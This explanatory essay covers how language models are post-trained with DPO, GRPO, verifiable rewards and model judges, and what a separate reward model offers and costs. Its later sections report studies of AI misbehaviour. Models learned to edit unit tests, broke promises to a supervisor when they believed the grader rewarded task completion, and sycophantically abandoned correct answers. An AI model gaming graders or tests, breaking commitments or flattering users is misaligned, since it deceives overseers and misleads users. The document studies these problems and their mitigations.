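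Implicit scores work better for whole solutions than for single steps. Gao and colleagues used several scorers to choose the best of up to 64 solutions to maths problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the chosen solutions were right 46.7% of the time using the implicit scorer and 47.3% using a strong explicit one. They also tested how well each scorer could find the mistaken step in solutions written in an unfamiliar format. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the implicit scorer got 25.4 out of 100 and the explicit one 38.2; with the 8-billion-parameter model, they got 42.2 and 45.3. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise describes implicit scorers as easy to scale but often poor at generalising.

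Gao and colleagues trace the weakness to the training loss, which constrains only the total of the step scores. If a correct two-step solution should total 3, the steps could score 1 and 2, or −5 and 8, and the loss would be the same. They fixed this by training the model to predict the final result from every partial solution, using the average log-ratio so far. This raised the score for finding mistakes from 25.4 to 39.1 with the smaller model and from 42.2 to 45.6 with the larger one. The new scorer still uses log-ratios, so an implicit reward can judge steps well when it is trained to do so.

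They also used the scorers in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average accuracy of the trained policies on five sets of maths problems:

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, final answers only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with the repaired scorer | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
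| The same, plus scores for unwritten tokens | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat training on final answers alone with both Qwen models but neither Llama model, while the repaired scorer helped with all four. The method in the last row uses the fact that a language model computes a probability for every possible next token at once, which an explicit reward model with a single output doesn't do. An implicit reward can therefore also score candidate tokens that the policy didn't generate, and the policy can learn from those alternatives without generating more solutions.

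## Which methods developers use, and what a reward model is still for

Published training recipes rarely use DPO or two-stage RLHF in pure form. Many developers run DPO and then reinforcement learning. They take rewards from programs and general-purpose language models as well as from networks trained on human choices.

### DPO in the recipes of 2023 and 2024

Hugging Face trained Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, without a reward model, samples from the policy or reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, then ran DPO on the public dataset UltraFeedback. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO on the same dataset for its Tülu 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Both recipes still depended on a judge, GPT-4, which had scored the answers in UltraFeedback.

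Meta combined DPO with an explicit reward model for Llama 3 in 2024. Over six rounds of training, people compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. In each round, the best model so far wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers, then ran DPO on the comparisons. Meta therefore used the reward model to select training examples, not to supply a reward for reinforcement learning. Meta also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Because new comparisons arrived between rounds, this method is closer to iterative DPO than to DPO on a fixed dataset.

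Tülu 3, released in November 2024, added a third stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This stage, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), uses a program to check each answer. For the DPO stage, a GPT model chose between answers from a pool of models that included the one in training. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, explains that including the model's own answers in the pairs makes DPO adjust the wording that the model uses.

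### When a program can check the answer

For a maths problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the right one and return a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. Developers then need no reward model or human preferences, but most still use reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward. They also avoid the usual difficulties of inferring a reward from people's choices, such as preference cycles and answers that nobody compared.

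The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it from a base model with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model learned to re-examine its work and try other approaches, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the main model, DeepSeek-R1.

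The base model mattered too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Without such solutions, GRPO would have had little to learn from, because it can't reward right answers that the model never samples.

GRPO removes only PPO's value network. It still averages rewards, which can come from a program, a judge or a learned reward model. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave their advantages unchanged, so GRPO, like DPO, is unaffected by the constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine.

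Some of the confusion may come from how developers describe their models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the Allen Institute, says that the 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model "due to the change to GRPO". The smaller versions had used PPO, with a program supplying the reward and a reward model supplying only the starting weights for the value network. The 32-billion-parameter version also got its reward from a program, but it didn't need those starting weights because GRPO has no value network.

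### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute published unusually full details of its next model in *Olmo 3* (2025). The reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, the chosen answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody judged individual pairs, and none of the answers came from Olmo itself.

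This method, *delta learning*, relies on the difference between the answers rather than the quality of the better one. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter development model on the chosen answers alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. So a fixed dataset of other models' answers can still help, although the test doesn't show whether pairs from Olmo itself would have helped more.

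The final stage used about 105,000 prompts and a modified form of GRPO. Programs checked maths, code and precise instructions, and a language model scored chat answers. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
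| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred chat answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning kept improving the skills that programs could check, but the AlpacaEval gain from DPO disappeared. Reinforcement learning also helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, so the team treated the two methods as complements.

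They dropped the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage and saw no resulting overoptimisation or instability. Without the penalty, any policy that always earns full reward is optimal, and the formula that links DPO to two-stage RLHF no longer describes the optimal policy, so the question of whether the two methods reach the same optimum doesn't apply to this stage.

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models to reason using GRPO on problems with checkable answers. It later used reinforcement learning to improve their general abilities, scoring responses with rules, a language model that compared them with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. It trained the smaller models mainly to imitate the larger ones.

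For its 2026 model V4, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different subjects, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged them by *on-policy distillation*. In this method, the new model writes answers and learns to match the experts' token probabilities on them. Distillation of this kind needs fresh samples but no reward model. Training usually minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{expert}})$, which is equivalent to KL-penalised reinforcement learning whose optimal policy is the expert, except that the expert's probabilities are available directly.

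| Model | Learned reward model | Fresh samples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 (2023) | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes, to select answers | Between rounds | No |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Only to start the value network | Yes | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | For general requests | Yes | GRPO |
| Largest Qwen3 models (2025) | For general requests | Yes | GRPO |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | No; programs and a model judge | In the last stage | Modified GRPO |
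| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | A model that judges in words | Yes | GRPO, then distillation |

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists more models from 2025 that still used DPO or a similar method. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 used a mixture of DPO and another direct method on data scored by a generative reward model. Liquid AI's LFM2 used DPO on partly fresh data before a final stage of RLVR. Lambert suggests that DPO works best for models trained on answers from many different teachers, as Olmo was, and that it produces a good model but not the best one. He thinks most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance.

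OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't check his view. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, states that every frontier laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning. That doesn't show whether these companies also use DPO, or how much of the reward comes from programs, judges or networks fitted to human choices. Companies that release their models' weights can also withhold training details. For example, NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed.

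### Model judges and written rubrics

No program can check whether an essay is persuasive or advice is tactful. For such tasks, developers increasingly ask a language model to judge the answer, which is the idea behind Direct-RLAIF. The Olmo 3 team had Qwen3 32B score each chat answer between 0 and 1, and gave it a reference answer when one existed.

The model in training can also be the judge. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions, using several votes to reduce errors. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench with one judgement and 89.6 with a vote of six. Voting reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones, and a model that judges itself may give high ratings to answers that share its own habits.

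A *rubric* is an explicit list of criteria for judging an answer. For a question about a persistent cough, the criteria might be that the answer mentions common causes, lists warning signs, says when to see a doctor and avoids a firm diagnosis. If the four criteria count equally and an answer meets three, its reward is 0.75. A developer who finds a fault in the rubric can rewrite a criterion, whereas correcting a fitted reward model usually means collecting more comparisons and training it again.

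DeepSeek-V4 uses this approach where answers are hard to verify. According to Kili Technology, which sells training data, a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text, replaced the usual scalar one. Kili says this reduced the need for human labels, although the model still requires data to guide the rubrics. The reward is still explicit because the policy receives a score from outside itself.

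### What a separate reward offers

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave the original safety case for a separate reward model in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed separating learning what people want from learning how to achieve it. People then only have to judge behaviour, which is often easier than producing it, and researchers can examine the learned objective separately from the agent that pursues it. Leike and colleagues also expected agents to exploit mistakes in the reward model, and recommended collecting new feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

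A reward model has uses besides reinforcement learning. It can filter a dataset, choose among a model's answers, as Meta did, or score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. A policy's implicit reward can do these jobs too, though often less accurately.

Inspection before use is harder to replace, because reading a preference dataset may not show what a model will learn from it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then used 11 different ways of telling them they were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up its right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

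The training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect, even though the method used to select them had worked for other behaviours.

The cause seems to be the pair of models that wrote the answers. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given one answer from each, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

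$$\frac{p_C(y_1|x)\,p_R(y_2|x)}{p_C(y_2|x)\,p_R(y_1|x)}$$

These are exactly the odds under a Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log\big(p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)\big)$. Training therefore favours whatever C does more often than R, including undesirable behaviour. Qwen3 32B gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained a student only on pairs from these two models, and it gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that rate to 0.6%.

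Six other direct methods produced at least as much of this behaviour as DPO, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone increased it less than half as much as DPO did. The choice of data could prevent the problem. Tülu 3's own DPO stage, which used a GPT judge and many models, slightly reduced the behaviour, but pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

A reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same reward if it had enough data, so training in two stages wouldn't remove the fault. But a developer could test the reward model on pairs in which one answer stands firm and the other gives in, and find the fault before training a policy. With DPO, the developer can run the equivalent test only after training. Either way, developers find only the faults they think to test for. Blank and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they didn't measure how much testing earlier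 would help.

### What a separate reward costs

Running a reward model or judge on every new answer takes compute, and generating those answers takes even more. The Olmo 3 team used about five times as much compute for generating answers as for updating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. DPO doesn't need this extra compute when it trains on existing answers, but online DPO does.

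A policy can also exploit a separate reward. It can find answers that the grader overrates, but it may also learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, even against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues call this second behaviour *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

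In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain how they separated the two. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

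| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with those of users, company leaders or an invented European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints were probably not just better at learning from the documents.

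This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it comes from one run of one model family. The study includes no model trained with DPO or another direct method, so it can't show that direct training is safer. Offline DPO never sends the model's answers to a grader during training, so the model has less opportunity to learn what the grader misses. The model can still learn unwanted habits from its data, as Olmo did. Online DPO keeps sending new answers to a judge, so it could plausibly create the same incentive as reinforcement learning.

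Replacing a learned reward model with a program doesn't remove the danger either. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b with rewards for passing unit tests, and the model learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much the grader's supposed preference changed the model's coding style. The effect was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

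### Making a reward harder to exploit

Several methods are meant to make learned rewards safer to optimise. Some train multiple reward models and lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree, but this fails when all the models make the same mistake. Others retrain or reweight the reward model as the policy's answers become less like the data the reward model was trained on.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that needs only one reward model and none of its training data. GRPO training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Their method reduces the influence of answers whose advantage could change sign with a small change in the reward model.

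Let $w$ be the reward model's final list of weights, $h_j$ the hidden embedding of answer $j$, and $\bar h$ the average embedding over all the answers to the prompt. The advantage of answer $j$ is then $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$ changes this advantage by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so the sign is safe as long as $\epsilon$ is below

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

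The method replaces each answer's advantage with its worst case, $A_j(1-\epsilon/\Delta_j)$. Suppose $\epsilon=0.05$ and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. If one answer's embedding is at distance 1 from the average and the other's is at distance 5, their advantages become 0.45 and 0.25. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 at distance 5 falls to −0.15, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model rated it above average.

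Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using a stronger reward model instead of people to judge the answers. In most settings it won more comparisons than ordinary GRPO, an ensemble of reward models and two other methods. But it accounts only for errors in the final weights. If the hidden embeddings make a bad answer look clearly better than the others, its advantage will seem reliable and the policy will still learn to give it.
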